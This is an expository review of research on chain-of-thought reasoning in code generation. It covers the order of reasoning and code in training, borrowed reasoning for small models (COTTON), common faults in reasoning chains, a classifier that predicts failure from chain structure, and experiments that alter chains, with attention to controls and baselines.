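When instruction-tuning examples include reasoning, whether it comes before or after the code may affect what the model learns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation*, built a training set that keeps the chain of thought separate from the program, so either could come first. They fine-tuned models on both orders and compared how well the models wrote code.

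Liu and colleagues report that the usual order, with the reasoning first, did not significantly improve the code. Training the models to write the program first and explain it afterwards worked better, by a relative 9.86%. A gain of that size would raise a 50% solve rate to about 54.9%.

An explanation written after the program cannot influence that program, so the benefit must have come from training. Learning to explain programs may have taught the models something about the tasks that helped even when they didn't write an explanation first.

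The experiment suggests that a model trained mainly to write reasoning and code in one order could do worse when a prompt requires the other. This might help explain why one instruction-tuned model loses accuracy and another doesn't, but nobody has tested this explanation on the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The experiment does not show that users should ask an ordinary model for the code first, since the reasoning would then come too late to help.

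Li and colleagues' Code Llama 7B benefited from learning to work out an undocumented function's purpose before writing it, so code first is not always the better order for training either. The model had to infer what the function should do, which a good description would have specified.

### Small models with borrowed reasoning

A small model may fail to benefit from a chain of thought because it writes a poor chain, or because it cannot turn a good one into code. Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by giving the model a good chain from another source.

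In *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prompted 11 models of under 10 billion parameters to write their own chains of thought, using methods that included self-planning and structured chain of thought. Most of the chains were poor, but all of the models wrote better code when they received good chains from another source.

The researchers then built COTTON, a version of Code Llama 7B that they fine-tuned on 9,264 pairs of problems and reasoning chains. ChatGPT helped to write and filter the chains. COTTON writes only the reasoning, and another model writes the program. These are the results for CodeT5+, a code model with 6 billion parameters:

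| Benchmark | No chain | COTTON's chain | Chain from ChatGLM, 130 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 26.2% | 42.7% | 36.6% |
| OpenEval | 20.2% | 35.4% | 32.0% |

A specialised 7-billion-parameter model wrote more useful chains than a general model nearly 20 times its size. Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5 with COTTON's chains scored higher on HumanEval than zero-shot GPT-4.

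These tests are interventions, since the added chain was the only change, and they show that CodeT5+ could follow a plan it had not written. But the chain may contain most of the solution. In one example, the task is to find the largest even number between two given numbers, and the chain gives the starting value of −1, the loop, the condition to check and the value to return. Three small models that had failed the task without the chain solved it with the chain, which required them to know Python but left little of the problem to work out.

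*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* suggests that smaller models may need explicit reasoning, while larger ones may have already learned the patterns during pretraining. Researchers have continued to train small models on reasoning since COTTON. *SEER* (2025) notes that small models typically cannot learn to reason from prompts alone, and has the model explore several lines of reasoning instead of copying one.

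### Faults in the written reasoning

Other researchers have read the chains to find out what separates success from failure. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, collected chains from six reasoning models on 100 BigCodeBench tasks. They asked each model to write its reasoning in numbered steps, so the chains may differ from the models' built-in reasoning. Twenty-one graduate students judged the chains, with three students per task.

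The most common fault was incomplete reasoning, which affected 44.5% of the 600 chains. These chains usually left out part of the problem; the text rarely broke off. Of all chains, 32.2% omitted edge cases, such as a missing file or an empty table. One task asked for a function that doubles the numbers in a set of data, including those inside longer pieces of text. The chain covered text that consisted entirely of a number but omitted numbers inside longer text.

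Programs with incomplete chains were only slightly more likely to fail. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.10 on ordinary tasks and −0.22 on hard ones. A model can handle an edge case in the code without mentioning it in the chain, and many omissions may involve cases that the tests never check.

The number of steps had no consistent relationship with success. On the 14 hard tasks, longer chains correlated with success for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (0.79) and with failure for DeepSeek-R1 (−0.58) and QwQ (−0.52). With so few tasks, of which Gemini solved four and DeepSeek two, a couple of unusual chains could change this apparent difference between models. On the other 86 tasks, all the correlations were close to zero.

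Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, studied 1,023 chains of thought from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The tasks were 230 Python functions from real projects and 111 requests for new features. Reviewers found faults in 76.4% of the chains, and traced 53.6% of the faults to the task description and 40.1% to the model's reasoning.

Gains may differ between studies partly because benchmarks provide different amounts of context. In one example, the task was to write a function that checks whether a certain optional module is available, but the description did not name the module. The model made up a placeholder name, and the program failed. Better reasoning could not have supplied the real name, because the model had only the prompt to work from.

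Good chains and working programs nearly always went together in this study:

| | Program passed | Program failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Chain judged correct** | 185 | 56 |
| **Chain judged faulty** | 25 | 757 |

By these counts, 23% of the correct chains came with a failing program, although the paper's text gives 18.5%. The model's program sometimes departed from its plan. The strong overall agreement between the reviewers' judgments and the program outcomes may come partly from the method, because reviewers of failed programs could see the reference solution and the error messages. For DeepSeek-R1 on the 230 functions, they judged all 70 chains with passing programs correct and all 160 with failing programs faulty. Reviewers who did not know whether a program had passed might have agreed with the outcome less often.

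Fang and colleagues measured the structure of the reasoning instead of relying on human judgement. They had a language model arrange each chain of thought into a "thought tree", in which every passage continues, rephrases or contradicts an earlier one. A classifier then used the tree's size and branching, along with features such as the chain's length and vocabulary, to predict whether the answer was right.

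The classifier was up to 89% accurate at predicting whether a model's answer was correct, but its accuracy should be compared with that of always making the same prediction. DeepSeek-R1 got 94% of single CRUXEval functions right, so always predicting "correct" would beat the classifier's 88%. The clearest evidence came from QwQ on filling in a missing block of code. QwQ got 49% right, so always predicting "incorrect" would be about 51% accurate, and the classifier reached 79%.

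Longer chains with more separate passages tended to fail. On CRUXEval, chains also tended to fail when step-by-step simulation of the program made up more of their text. Harder functions require more simulation and are also easier to get wrong, so this does not mean that simulation causes errors.

### Changing the reasoning

All three groups also tried to improve accuracy by changing the reasoning, which is a better test of cause. But they mostly started with failed answers, and a model will get some of these right on a second attempt even if nothing else changes. A fair test therefore has to compare the new method with a plain retry.

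Xue and colleagues asked the models to repeat failed tasks with chains 10% to 100% longer. This corrected some answers, but the number corrected did not rise steadily with chain length. In one case, going from six steps to nine added checks for a missing file, an empty file and columns without numbers, and the new program passed, plausibly helped by the extra steps. But they also found that o3-mini could correct earlier failures without guidance, so some of the other corrections may have come from trying again rather than from the longer chains.

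Shortening the chains of successful answers had the opposite problem, since some of those answers would fail on a second attempt even with the chain unchanged. Cuts of 10–30% often did no harm on ordinary tasks, but after a cut of only 10%, most models failed the hard tasks they had solved before. One chain that shrank from seven steps to four no longer mentioned reading the input file or writing the output, and the program failed. The results for hard tasks, like the correlations, depend on a handful of answers.

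Zhang and colleagues had the models repair faulty chains and then write new programs. They gave one of three kinds of feedback, and the simplest, which said only that the steps had problems, serves as a rough control. The table shows how many of the 230 functions each model then got right, calculated from the reported percentages:

| Feedback | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
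| The steps have problems | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| Possible types of error | 5 | 13 | 7 |
| Description of the actual error | 10 | 17 | 9 |

Each model fixed two to six more functions when told the actual error than when given the vague warning. This is some evidence that the faults in the chains had caused failures, but the effect was small. The detailed descriptions may also have given away part of the solution, since they came from a review that used the reference code. On the feature requests, no model fixed more than 3%, even with detailed feedback.

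Fang and colleagues had models retry wrong answers whose chains of thought looked unusual, using a prompt based on the features that predicted failure. On single CRUXEval functions, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 16 of 20 answers and QwQ corrected 42 of 65. On two chained functions, DeepSeek-R1 corrected 11 of 51 and QwQ corrected 4 of 30.

The researchers retried only answers they already knew to be wrong, so the test could not show whether the method would also make correct answers wrong. They also did not compare it with a plain retry. Even if the new prompt caused all 16 corrections, they would add only 2 percentage points to DeepSeek-R1's score on the 800 functions. A user would not know which answers were wrong and would have to rely on a classifier that, for this model, was less accurate than assuming every answer was right.
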